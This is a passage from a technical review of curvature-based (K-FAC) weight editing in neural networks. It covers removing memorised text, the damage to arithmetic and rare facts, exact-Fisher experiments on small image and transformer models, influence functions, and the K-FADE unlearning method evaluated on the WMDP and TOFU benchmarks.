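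Dividing by the original score also makes performance look more robust on multiple-choice tests than on open-ended ones, because guessing earns some points. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing scores roughly 10 percent. If that is subtracted from the scores before and after the edit, the model kept less than half of its mathematical ability on this test, compared with the 68 percent in the table. The broad contrast between arithmetic and logic remains after this correction, but the exact percentages are not directly comparable across tests.

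### Rare and common facts

To see which facts the edit removed, Merullo and colleagues tested the model on 26 kinds of factual relation from the Relations dataset, such as a country and its largest city. Overall accuracy fell from 74.9 to 64.4 percent. Scores on common relations, including country to largest city and band to lead singer, changed by a few points at most. The score on company to chief executive, one of the rarest relations, fell by 78 percent of its original value.

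One would expect this if rare facts use directions that contribute little to the average curvature. But the order of the relations is only a rough guide to frequency. Merullo and colleagues took it from an earlier study of OLMo-1, which had different training data. That study ranked relations by how regularly the model represented them, which tends to increase with frequency. The training text of OLMo-2 is public, so one could count how often each pair of names occurs together and test individual facts.

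Rare facts may also be easier to destroy by any method. A model that has seen a fact only a few times may rate the right answer only slightly more probable than the next one, so a small disturbance can reverse their order. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) cites earlier findings that ordinary compression disproportionately harms rare examples and tasks that depend on knowledge. The frequency pattern is therefore consistent with the curvature explanation but does not rule out others.

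The K-FAC edit and BalancedSubnet can't be compared on Relations, because the BalancedSubnet score appears to be in different units. The results table gives 74.855 for the unedited model, 64.390 for the K-FAC edit and 0.268 for BalancedSubnet. The last number means 26.8 percent if it is a fraction, and a nearly total loss if it is already a percentage. Either would be surprising, because the model kept 97 to 98 percent of its score on the other two tests of facts from memory after the BalancedSubnet edit.

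### Matching activations to losses

Merullo and colleagues also asked whether the curvature spectrum could explain which tasks suffered. For each of four tasks, they divided the activation on memorised text by the activation on the task in the three edited layers, then did the same with clean text. They computed these ratios for the steepest tenth and the flattest half of the eigenvectors.

Memorised text activated the flat directions about 1.6 times as strongly as OpenBookQA did with the fact supplied. Boolean expressions also looked more like clean text than memorised text. For SimpleMath and closed-book TriviaQA, activation relative to clean text was higher in the flat directions than in the steep ones. The edit harmed SimpleMath and TriviaQA but spared the other two tasks.

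The match is encouraging, but it is not yet a prediction, because Merullo and colleagues made the comparison to explain losses they had already observed. There are only six ways to choose two tasks from four, so a measure unrelated to the damage would pick the correct pair one time in six. They also give no correlation between the ratios and the sizes of the losses. A proper test would compute the ratios for all 27 BIG-Bench Hard tasks and all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects before the edit, and use them to rank the expected losses. Navigation would be a good test case because it is labeled a reasoning task, which suggests little harm.

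The ratios may also reflect the prompt format. Each SimpleMath prompt contains only five solved sums followed by a new one, and bare digits may activate unusual directions whether or not the model calculates anything. Prompts that ask the model to copy the same numbers would control for this.

### Why arithmetic suffers

Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for the arithmetic loss but say they can only speculate about which is right. The model may have memorised the answers to sums, or it may calculate them using precise directions that few other tasks need.

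Memorisation is plausible for small numbers, since there are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers to add and a model trained on four trillion tokens has probably seen many of them. Goodfire compares the result to people's reliance on memorised multiplication tables. But studies of other language models have found something more general than a table of answers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) replaced the activations of single neurons with those from a different sum and measured how the answer changed. In the middle and late layers of Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough to produce correct answers. Many of these neurons followed simple rules. One responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and made those numbers more likely as answers. Together, these narrow rules produce the correct answer for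 many sums.

Later work also suggests that different kinds of arithmetic problems share neurons. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2 percent of that layer's MLP, that are used both for ordinary addition and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model computes 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains that the neurons work on remainders: separate groups add the two numbers modulo 2, 5 and 10, and the results jointly identify the sum. The researchers changed the month in the answer by altering these representations, but they had to amplify them to many times their natural size. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) also reports a small set of neurons used for bare sums, code and word problems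 alike.

These findings favour the second explanation, since storing each sum as a separate string would not explain why a model reuses an addition mechanism for calculations with months. But they come from other models, so they do not show what the edit removed from OLMo-2. They also suggest a simpler reason for some of the loss. In Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers like OLMo-2 7B, Nikankin and colleagues could read the answer to a sum in the activations only from layer 16 onwards, and they traced the answer to the MLPs in those layers. If OLMo-2 works similarly, Merullo and colleagues edited three of the layers that produce numerical answers.

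A third possibility is that the text used to estimate the curvature contained too little arithmetic. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) lists 24 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and proof code among the 3.9 trillion tokens of the pretraining mixture, or 0.6 percent. A sample of 20 million tokens in the same proportions would include about 120,000 such tokens, plus any arithmetic on ordinary web pages. The later training stage drew on a pool containing another 10.7 billion tokens of mathematics, much of it synthetic word problems, so the sample may have included more mathematics than this estimate.

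Arithmetic was therefore probably present but rare. That makes this explanation hard to separate from the second, because whether a direction is rarely used depends on the text sampled. K-FAC also makes rare directions look rarer than they are, by a factor of about 160 if mathematical text made up 0.6 percent of the sample and had its own input and output directions.

### Is arithmetic fragile under any edit?

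Arithmetic also breaks under edits that ignore curvature, although in all three explanations curvature determines what the edit harms. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) deleted a quarter of the layers from three families of language models, then asked for the first token of the answer to sums such as (7 + 5) − 6. Average accuracy fell from 72.5 to 29 percent, and further training on answers from the original models raised it only to 51.1 percent. Similar training restored up to 90 percent of original performance on multiple-choice benchmarks. One pruned model set up a word problem about eggs correctly but calculated 32 × 6 as 364 instead of 192, much like the error in the sheep problem.

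The BalancedSubnet results are evidence against the idea that arithmetic is fragile under any edit. BalancedSubnet raised perplexity more than the K-FAC edit did, yet it took only 2 points off multi-step arithmetic, compared with 17.6 for K-FAC. It did far more harm on other tasks, including a fall of 18.4 points on a test of adjective order. But it may have missed the neurons used for arithmetic. Singular value truncation would be a better control, since it suppressed recitation about as well as K-FAC in the 7B model, but Merullo and colleagues' benchmark tables do not include it.

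The order of the losses may also be specific to this model. In *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) pruned twelve public models and also stored their weights at lower precision. They then measured the change in loss on mathematics, code and question answering. The order of the three differed between model families. They did not use K-FAC, but their result is a reason not to generalise from one edited model. The follow-up work on K-FAC does not settle the question, because *K-FAC Memorization Suppression* covers only recitation and perplexity, and Bernstein and colleagues studied image classifiers.

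### An experiment to separate the explanations

One could recompute the factors after adding many sums to the text sample, apply the edit again at the same perplexity, and test the model on sums left out of the sample. If the model still solves the left-out sums, it must use shared directions to calculate different sums, and the original edit removed those directions because they were rare in the text. If it solves only the added sums, it has probably memorised answers one by one. If it solves neither group, damage to sensitive layers is the more likely cause. Deleting random components instead would test that explanation directly.

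The sums should include numbers long enough that most pairs never occur in the training text. Four-digit numbers, for example, form 81 million ordered pairs. OLMo-2's training text is public, so anyone can check which sums it contains. The comparison should use only problems that the unedited model solves. If the edited model gets worse only on sums from the training text, that would indicate that the answers were memorised. An equal loss on unseen sums would mean that the edit had damaged the ability to calculate.

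## The same removal with exact curvature in small networks

K-FAC makes rare content look flatter than it is, so the link between flatness and memorisation could partly be an artefact of the approximation. Bernstein and colleagues repeated the removal in small networks using the exact Fisher matrix of each layer, which does not assume that activations and gradients are independent.

Most of their experiments used ResNet-20, a twenty-layer image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization and variability can coexist*, put its size at about 270,000 weights. The first layer has only 432, so its Fisher matrix has about 187,000 entries. The largest layers have 36,864 weights each, which gives 1.4 billion entries, still few enough for one large graphics processor. Bernstein and colleagues did not sample labels. For each image they summed over all ten classes,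 weighting each class by the network's own probability. They then kept only the part of a layer's weight vector $w$ that lies along the $k$ steepest eigenvectors:

$$w_{\text{edited}}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}(u_i^\top w)\,u_i .$$

An exact eigenvector, reshaped into a matrix, generally has a rank above one, so this edit can act along directions that no single K-FAC component represents. It also includes a repair step that the language-model edit lacked. ResNet-20 rescales its convolutional layers' outputs using their mean and variance over the data, and Bernstein and colleagues re-estimated those statistics after every removal.

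These experiments test whether flat directions carry memorised content when the curvature is exact. They do not test K-FAC's accuracy, because the controls used singular vectors and random directions and did not include a K-FAC edit on the same networks.

### Random-noise images

The first experiment added 500 images of random noise to the 50,000 training photographs. Each noise image matched the mean and variance of a randomly chosen class but had an independently chosen label. Nothing in such an image predicts its label, so the network can only learn the label by memorising it. The network learned to classify the whole training set perfectly.

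Bernstein and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix on all the images and edited one layer at a time. In the first layer, about 45 directions were enough for near-maximum accuracy on photographs, including ones the network had not trained on, while accuracy on the noise images was below 30 percent (chance is 10 percent). In the last layer, accuracy on photographs and noise rose together as $k$ increased, and the steepest 5 percent of directions held nearly all the useful information. They conclude that the network represents the two kinds of image alike by that stage, so the edit cannot separate them.

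The first-layer result may have more to do with the noise's fine-grained variation than with memorisation. The noise matches the mean and variance of photographs but lacks their similarity between neighbouring pixels, so it varies much more at fine scales. Removing the flat directions could make the network less sensitive to that variation. Giving every noise image the same label could test this. The network could then learn a general rule for noise, and an edit that targets memorisation should leave that rule intact.

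The result also does not show that the first layer stores the labels, because an edit to an early layer can block recall by changing what reaches the layers that hold the memory. Each first-layer filter covers three by three pixels, so the network must distinguish one noise image from another mostly in later layers. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) describes memorisation as distributed across neurons throughout a network.

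### Wrong labels, and the choice of data

Mislabelled photographs avoid the problem of appearance because they look like correctly labelled ones. In a second network, Bernstein and colleagues changed 10 percent of the training labels to a random wrong class and again trained to perfect accuracy. Keeping only the steepest first-layer directions reduced recall of the wrong labels more than it reduced correct classification, but the network still recalled some of them. The edited network also gave the true labels of those images at a rate well above chance.

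In the third-to-last layer, the result depended on which images went into the Fisher matrix. With only correctly labelled images, accuracy on training and test photographs reached its maximum while recall of the wrong labels was still incomplete, but this gap narrowed with a sample of all the training images. Bernstein and colleagues then edited the whole network at once, using the exact block for each layer and ignoring the links between layers. The steepest directions mainly served the true classification task when the data were correctly labelled, but the separation between that task and recall of the wrong labels broke down with all the data.

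Bernstein and colleagues do not identify the cause, but the averages suggest one. If a tenth of the images have wrong labels,

$$F_{\text{all}}=0.9\,F_{\text{clean}}+0.1\,F_{\text{wrong}} .$$

Suppose a tenth of the images are mislabelled, and these have an average curvature of 50 along a direction that the clean images do not use. The curvature along that direction is 5 when averaged over all the images and zero when averaged over the clean ones. In the full average, the direction therefore ranks above one with a curvature of 1 on every image. Averaging hides memorised content only if the content is rare, which a tenth of the data is not, or spread over many directions.

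In a more extreme case, Bauer and colleagues trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10 with all the labels shuffled, so that there was nothing general to learn. The share of moderate and large Fisher eigenvalues grew during training, whereas it shrank with the real labels. Memorised content is therefore not inherently flat, but it can be flat relative to shared structure if the data contain any.

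Choosing clean images normally requires knowing which labels are wrong. Merullo and colleagues seem not to have needed this for their K-FAC edit of the vision transformer, since they drew their 10,000 images from the training set, but they edited only two of its twelve layers. *SAP* (Kodge, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2024) selects clean images automatically by taking the 1,000 training images with the lowest loss. It finds the principal directions of those images' activations at each layer, then shrinks the weights along the minor ones. These directions are the eigenvectors of K-FAC's input factor, computed on the selected images. With 10 percent wrong labels on CIFAR-10, this raised the test accuracy of a larger network, ResNet18, from 88.6 to 90.1 percent. Retraining without the mislabelled images gave 93.2 percent, so the edit closed about a third of the gap.

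For a language model, the nearest equivalent to clean data is text written after its training ended. Curvature measured on such text would contain little from memorised passages, apart from quotations and stock phrases. Nobody would need to list the memorised passages first.

### Memorised tasks in a small transformer

Bernstein and colleagues also trained a three-block transformer on a task closer to language modelling. Each prompt contained up to 20 pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ had five numbers and $y=w^\top x$ for a hidden vector $w$. The model had to predict $y$ for a new $x$. It could work out $w$ from the pairs, five of which are normally enough, or it could memorise the limited set of vectors used in training and recognise which one applied. With few training vectors, the model first improved on unseen vectors and then got worse as it memorised the training set.

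Keeping only the steepest directions of the second block's MLP partly reversed this. Performance on unseen vectors improved, closing about half the gap to its best point earlier in training, while performance on the memorised vectors fell. The model never saw the vectors themselves, so the edit acted on something more abstract than a stored string.

The same removal helped in only one of the six components. In the other five, including the second block's attention layer and the other two MLPs, it only hurt performance. Identifying the one that benefited required tests on unseen tasks.

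### How widely images share a direction

To see which images make a direction steep, Bernstein and colleagues split the curvature along each eigenvector $u_k$ into contributions from single images, $c_i=u_k^\top F_i u_k$. The participation ratio measures how evenly $n$ images contribute:

$$\Psi_k=\frac{\left(\sum_i c_i\right)^2}{n\sum_i c_i^2}.$$

It is 1 if all images contribute equally and $1/n$ if only one contributes. If ten out of 100 images contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, it is $10^2/(100\times10)=0.1$.

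In the first layer of the network trained with noise images, the ratio fell roughly tenfold from the steepest directions, where photographs dominated, to the flattest, where noise images did. This fits the argument that averaging flattens rarely used directions. It does not fit the stronger claim that each memorised image has a direction nearly to itself, because the layer has 432 weights and therefore only 432 perpendicular directions, fewer than the number of noise images.

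The removal affected the mislabelled images more than the correctly labelled ones, which is harder to explain. The two groups contributed in a constant ratio across the whole first-layer spectrum, so curvature concentrated in the flat directions cannot be the reason.

Recalling an arbitrary label may need more precise input than recognising a dog. The network could use the same first-layer filters for both tasks, and an equal loss of detail would then harm recall more. In that case, the edit works because memories are fragile and does not show where they are stored. Participation ratios also describe only small changes around the trained weights, so they could miss a dependence that appears after a large edit.

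### Removing the directions of one image

In another experiment, Bernstein and colleagues removed the steepest directions of a single image's own Fisher matrix. With ten classes, this matrix has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues, because the probabilities sum to 1. Noise images lost their labels more often than photographs did, and the difference grew as they removed more directions. Mislabelled images also lost their labels more often than correctly labelled ones, and after the removal the network gave their true labels more often than the wrong labels it had memorised.

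The effect on other images of the same kind shows whether they share directions. The table gives the percentage of images in each group that still received their training labels after the removal. All three groups started at 100 percent.

| Source of the removed directions, and group tested | 1 removed | 2 | 4 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One noise image; all noise images | 98.4 | 96.1 | 90.5 | 75.6 |
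| One photograph; 5,000 training photographs | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| One mislabelled image; all mislabelled images | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.8 |

Removing nine directions for one noise image destroyed the labels of about 122 of the 500, so noise images share directions heavily, even though they contribute mostly to the flat end of the first-layer spectrum. Mislabelled images hardly affect each other, as expected if their directions were private, yet they contribute evenly across that spectrum. Neither group fits the simple account that memories are flat because they are private. However, the participation ratios cover only the first layer, and the two measurements need not agree in detail.

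### The barcode model

Bernstein and colleagues also analyse a linear model for which they can calculate the benefit of removal exactly. Each example has $r$ informative features and $d$ "barcode" features. The barcode features are random numbers with variance 1 that identify the example but are unrelated to its labels. Informative feature $i$ is $\mu_iu_i$, where $\mu_i$ is the feature's size (not an eigenvalue of $A$) and $u_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. The correct value of label $i$ is $a_iu_i$, but in training its sign flips with probability $\rho_i$.

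On average, the flipped label equals $1-2\rho_i$ times the correct one. The rest is noise with variance $4a_i^2\rho_i(1-\rho_i)$, which the informative features cannot predict. In a finite training set, the barcodes correlate with this noise by chance, so a least-squares fit gives them nonzero weights $\hat\Theta_z$, which are the model's memorisation.

A new example has new barcodes, so the memorised weights only add error. The new barcodes average zero and are independent of everything else, so the added squared error is simply the expected sum of the squared weights. Let $\Sigma$ be the diagonal matrix of the label-noise variances, and let $M$ be the matrix of summed products of the barcodes over the training examples, after subtracting whatever the informative features can predict. The expected sum is then $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)$ times the average trace of $M^{-1}$. The subtraction leaves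 $n-r$ degrees of freedom, and for Gaussian barcodes the average of $M^{-1}$ is the identity matrix divided by $n-r-d-1$. Deleting the barcode weights after training therefore lowers the risk, which is the expected squared error on new examples with correct labels, by

$$\Delta R=\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)\,\frac{d}{n-r-d-1},\qquad n-r>d+1 .$$

For $n=1{,}000$ examples, $r=10$ and $d=200$, the reduction is $(200/789)\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)$, or $0.253\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)$. If every $a_i$ is 1 and a tenth of the labels flip, $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is 3.6 and the risk falls by 0.91. With 10,000 examples, chance correlations are weaker and the reduction is only $0.020\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)$. Deletion does not repair the informative weights, so predictions are still, on average, only 0.8 times the correct value.

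This calculation assumes that someone knows which features are barcodes. The projection has to find them from curvature, which in a linear model with squared error is the variance of the features. In a finite sample, the barcodes' eigenvalues spread out around 1, and an informative feature stands clear of them only if

$$\mu_i^2>1+\sqrt{\frac{d}{n-r}} .$$

In the example, the threshold is 1.45. A useful feature with a variance of 1.3 varies more than any barcode, but its eigenvector mixes with theirs, so cutting the flat directions also removes part of the feature. With 10,000 examples the threshold falls to 1.14, but it never falls below 1.

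Like the K-FAC edit, the projection ignores the weights when ranking directions. It can therefore remove a feature that has little variance but determines a large label through a large weight, $a_i/\mu_i$.

Removal does not always help, even in this model. When few labels flip, the risk falls steadily as the projection keeps more directions, so removing nothing works best. Keeping an intermediate number of directions works best only at higher flip rates. Language models are probably closer to the low-flip case, because most memorised text is not a mistake.

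The model explains why removing noise can improve predictions, but it does not explain why memorised content should lie in flat directions, because the chosen variances put the barcodes there. All the examples also share the same 200 barcode directions, which can fit only about a fifth of the label noise ($200/990$), whereas ResNet-20 fitted every wrong label.

### A local measure and a large edit

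The Fisher matrix describes the effect of small changes to the weights, but the projection changes them a lot. If the first layer's weights were spread evenly over the 432 directions, keeping only 45 would remove about 90 percent of their squared length. Bernstein and colleagues find it surprising that a local measure predicts the effect of such a large change.

The estimate can fail badly for confident predictions. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens and gives the memorised one a probability of 0.99. An edit lowers the difference between their scores by 9.19, which reduces that probability to 0.01. The curvature with respect to the score difference is $0.99\times0.01=0.0099$. The second-order term therefore predicts a rise in loss of $\tfrac12\times0.0099\times9.19^2=0.42$, but the true rise is 4.6.

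Pruning experiments show the same problem across whole networks. In *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning*, Laurent, Ballas and colleagues (2020) deleted weights from image classifiers using the diagonal second-order estimate of Optimal Brain Damage. When they deleted all the selected weights in one step, with no penalty on large changes, the loss diverged in all five runs. Spreading the deletion over as many as 140 steps and recomputing the estimate each time greatly reduced the damage.

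Curvature also changes as an edit moves the weights, so a direction that is flat at the trained weights may be much steeper halfway through the edit. In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) traced low-loss paths between separately trained CIFAR-10 networks. Along the path they examined in detail, the whole measured curvature spectrum rose away from the ends, even where the loss stayed nearly constant.

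Large models tolerate some large changes to their weights. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the weights of several language models. Benchmark scores hardly changed until the weights had moved a certain distance, then collapsed. The likelihood of the text changed smoothly, so damage can grow while scores remain stable. In the worst direction, even a small change destroyed every ability they tested. Local curvature does not show how far the weights can move before scores collapse.

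Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the projection may change the weights a lot while only slightly changing what the network computes. They cite *Information geometry for multiparameter models* (2021), which treats all the predictions a model can make as a geometric shape. For many scientific models this shape is a "hyperribbon", long in a few directions and extremely thin in most others. A large change in the weights can leave the predictions almost the same if it moves the model across a thin direction.

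Small Fisher eigenvalues do not establish that a network has this shape. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015) points out that the eigenvalues change when the same model is described with different parameters, so it measures the shape's widths directly. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025), in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, add that deep networks can fit even random labels, so the full range of their predictions is not thin. They find that networks stay close to a low-dimensional set of predictions during training, which they attribute to the structure of the data. But that finding is about training, and nothing guarantees that a network stays close to this set after most of a layer's directions are deleted.

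A direct test would remove the flat part of the weights gradually, applying $t\,d$ for an edit $d$ as $t$ rises from 0 to 1. It would compare the actual change in the network's predictions with the estimate $\tfrac12t^2d^\top Fd$, separately for ordinary and memorised examples. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026) build a similar check into a K-FAC-based unlearning method in *Not Every Change Is Necessary*. They limit the amount of forgetting required at each step, run the edited model, and reject the step if its actual effect is too far from the predicted one. After changing an attention block, they also recompute the curvature of the MLP that follows it, because the MLP now receives different activations.

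## Locating and removing a chosen set of sequences

Deleting flat components removes whatever lies in them, so a developer who has to remove one person's biography or one body of technical documents needs a more targeted method. The usual approach computes the gradient of the loss on the text to be removed (the forget set) and combines it with curvature measured on a retain set, which is text on which the model's predictions should stay the same.

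### The inverse-curvature update

Let $g_f$ be the gradient of the forget-set loss, and let $F$ be the Fisher matrix estimated on the retain set. A small change $d$ in the weights raises the forget loss by about $g_f^\top d$. It also shifts the model's predictions on the retain set by about $\tfrac12 d^\top F d$, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. This second expression has no slope term, because the divergence from the original model starts at its minimum, zero. To find the change that raises the forget loss most for a fixed shift elsewhere, one sets the derivative of $g_f^\top d-\tfrac{\kappa}{2}d^\top Fd$ to zero, where the constant $\kappa$ enforces the limit on the shift:

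$$g_f=\kappa Fd\quad\Longrightarrow\quad d=\frac1\kappa\,F^{-1}g_f .$$

The best change is therefore the forget gradient multiplied by the inverse curvature. With K-FAC, this only requires dividing each coefficient by a number. If $\Gamma$ is the forget gradient for one weight matrix and $\gamma_{ij}=u_i^\top\Gamma v_j$ is its coefficient on a curvature component, the update is

$$D=\eta\sum_{i,j}\frac{\gamma_{ij}}{\lambda_i\mu_j+\delta}\,u_iv_j^\top ,$$

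with step size $\eta$ and damping $\delta$.

Suppose two components both have a forget gradient of 1, but their curvatures are 10 and 0.1. With damping of 0.1 and a step size of 1, the steep component changes by $1/10.1=0.099$ and the flat one by $1/0.2=5$. The flat component then accounts for 98 percent of the estimated rise in the forget loss. Without damping, the flat component would change by 10.

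Dividing by the curvature puts the update mostly in flat directions, even though the forget set depends equally on both components. The update's position is therefore poor evidence of where the model stores the text. The forget gradient before the division is more informative, although it too describes only the effect of small changes.

The same formula follows from the aim of imitating a model trained without the forget set. For example, a model that predicts its single weight $\theta$ for every case, trained on the values 1, 1, 1 and 5 to minimize half the sum of squared errors, settles on their mean, 2. The forget gradient for the 5 is $2-5=-3$, and the curvature of the three remaining cases is 3. Adding $-3/3$ to the weight gives 1, the mean of the remaining values. Including the forgotten case would raise the curvature to 4 and give 1.25 instead, so the curvature should come from the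 retain set alone.

*Loss is Not Behavior* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, 2026) proves that this step reproduces retraining exactly in linear regression. It also shows why a higher forget loss is not always better. A common alternative minimises the retain loss minus the forget loss. In the four-value example, this gives a weight of −1, which is further from the forgotten 5 but wrong for the three values the model should keep. In general, the error depends on how much the forget cases overlap with the others after weighting by the inverse retain curvature. Zhao and colleagues suggest computing this overlap in advance to identify forget sets that will be hard to remove cleanly.

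Neither derivation is guaranteed to hold for a language model, which is not linear and is rarely at a minimum of its loss. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, Zhao and colleagues compared several gradient-based methods at the same forget loss as a retrained network. The methods' predictions could still differ widely from each other and from those of the retrained network.

### Tracing an output back to training text

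Influence functions use the same inverse to ask which training passages affected a given output. If $g_q$ is the gradient of the loss on the output in question and $g_z$ is the gradient on a training passage $z$, the influence score is

$$I(z,q)=g_q^\top F^{-1}g_z .$$

A positive score means that slightly more training on $z$ would lower the loss on the output. Because K-FAC gives each weight matrix its own block, the score is a sum with one term per matrix. Adding the terms within a layer shows how much of the estimated influence passes through it. The layers through which a small training update on one text would affect the loss on another need not be the layers where the model stores either text.

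In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues used EK-FAC to extend the method to large language models with up to 52 billion weights. The ranking of passages depends on which layers are used. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) reports that middle attention layers often give more reliable signals than the first embedding layers, which turn tokens into vectors.

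Influence scores were originally meant to predict the effect of retraining without a passage. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) explains that this interpretation holds for a strictly convex loss at its minimum. For neural networks, the scores approximate the effect of giving a passage more weight while keeping the model close to its current state. A passage can therefore score high because the model would respond to it, even if it is not the reason the model learned the behaviour.

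Sindlinger and colleagues tested this by retraining. They trained one model with, and one without, the training sentences that contained a grammatical pattern or the names in a fact. They kept only the test cases that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so that the removed sentences were known to matter. They then scored training sentences by the difference in their influence on a correct sentence and an incorrect one, and counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences came from the removed group.

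For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86 percent of the top ten came from the removed group. The figure was at most 51 percent for word order in questions and for words like "anymore" that need a negation, at most 30 percent for reflexive pronouns such as "himself", and at most 35 percent for facts. K-FAC was the best of the three influence methods on all four grammatical patterns and close to the best on facts. Keyword search beat K-FAC on reflexive pronouns, where every sentence the search retrieved was correct.

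Many of the apparent misses were still relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". The results were less useful for facts. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66 percent of K-FAC's top sentences mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, and 19 percent mentioned both. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models, each with a single random seed, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger models.

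The retraining also showed that it is hard to define a forget set for a fact, because deleting the sentences that state the fact does not reliably remove it, even with perfect retraining. The Wikipedia model gave correct answers for about 660 of the 3,221 facts that its training text supported. Removing the relevant sentences and retraining eliminated 261 of these, leaving roughly 400. The filters may have missed some mentions, and some answers may have been guessable from related text.

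### How K-FADE works

McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, developed the inverse-curvature update into K-FADE (K-FAC for Distribution Erasure), a practical method for language models. They first run the retain set through the model and estimate $A$ and $G$ for the up and down matrices of the MLPs, using labels sampled from the model. As in the example with four values, they leave the forget set out of this estimate. They found that including it generally caused more change on other text.

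They then split the forget set into $K$ equal parts, one for each step. At each step they compute the average gradient $g$ of the forgetting objective on one part, multiply it by the damped inverse to get $r=F^{-1}g$, and update the weights:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{g^\top r}}\,r .$$

The square root controls the size of the step. Without damping, $r^\top Fr=g^\top r$, so the estimated shift in the retain-set predictions is

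$$\frac12\,\frac{\alpha^2}{g^\top r}\,r^\top Fr=\frac{\alpha^2}{2},$$

however large or small the gradient is. A step size of 0.01, for instance, allows an estimated shift of 0.00005. McKinney and colleagues found that this made several steps with the same $\alpha$ more stable and let them change the damping without choosing a new step size. Between steps they can estimate the curvature again at the new weights.

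They use the usual cross-entropy loss when the aim is to imitate retraining. For suppressing a whole topic, they found a different objective more effective:

$$\ell_{\text{margin}}=-z_y+\log\sum_{i\ne y}e^{z_i},$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the token to suppress. If the model gives that token a probability of $p$, the gradient of this objective is the cross-entropy gradient divided by $1-p$. At $p=0.99$ it is 100 times as large. This matters for memorised text, whose most confidently predicted tokens contribute almost nothing to an average cross-entropy gradient. With the margin objective they count as much as the others.

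### Suppressing a topic

McKinney and colleagues tested topic suppression on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which uses multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They edited layers 3 to 6 of Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model, taking four steps on biology documents and four on cybersecurity documents. They used EK-FAC and re-estimated the curvature at every step.

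They compared K-FADE with two methods that use no curvature. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) disrupts the model's activations on the forget set and penalises changes to activations on other text. Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) trains the model towards harmless, fluent answers. The table includes results for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 rates the model's conversational answers. The last column gives the average Kullback–Leibler divergence per token from the original model, measured on answers to 30,000 everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset.

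| Model | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Change on instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3 | 44.7 | 58.4 | 7.20 | 0 |
| ELM | 29.8 | 27.3 | 56.7 | 6.86 | 0.067 |
| RMU | 30.4 | 27.1 | 57.5 | 6.71 | 0.053 |
| K-FADE | 30.1 | 27.7 | 57.2 | 6.91 | 0.029 |

All three methods brought accuracy close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, and K-FADE and RMU had nearly the same MMLU scores. K-FADE's clearest advantage is in the last column, where its change is 45 percent smaller than RMU's. McKinney and colleagues did not use the Alpaca instructions to estimate the curvature, so the protection extended beyond the retain set.

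The changes behind the average were very uneven. K-FADE and RMU changed most answers little but turned a small number into gibberish, while ELM changed nearly all answers to some degree. Some of the worst answers after K-FADE had a divergence of about 17. Fifty such answers among 30,000 would produce an average of 0.028 on their own.

The gibberish appeared mainly on cell biology, virology and genetics, including harmless requests such as comparing two DNA sequences. McKinney and colleagues attribute this to the forget set, which consisted of virology papers. The retain set probably contributed too, because for the biology steps it contained only general Wikipedia text. Directions used mainly for biology would therefore have had low curvature, and the update could change them freely. For the cybersecurity steps, McKinney and colleagues added harmless cybersecurity documents to the retain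 set. Adding harmless biology documents for the biology steps would test whether the damage comes from a gap in the retain set.

### Imitating a model that never saw the text

The Task of Fictitious Unlearning (TOFU) compares unlearning directly with retraining. Researchers fine-tune a model on questions and answers about invented authors, try to remove what it learned about some of them, and compare the result with a model fine-tuned only on the rest. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares how strongly the two models prefer true answers over false ones. A value near 1 means the test found no difference. Utility combines nine measures of how well the model keeps its other knowledge.

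McKinney and colleagues applied one K-FADE step with plain K-FAC to Llama-2-7B. The table gives their results for removing 10 percent of the authors. The last three columns show the overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers, from 0 to 1. SimNPO and SOUL are earlier unlearning methods, and SOUL uses a diagonal estimate of curvature.

| Model | Forget quality | Utility | Forgotten authors | Retained authors | Real authors |
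|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Gradient ascent | $2\times10^{-16}$ | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
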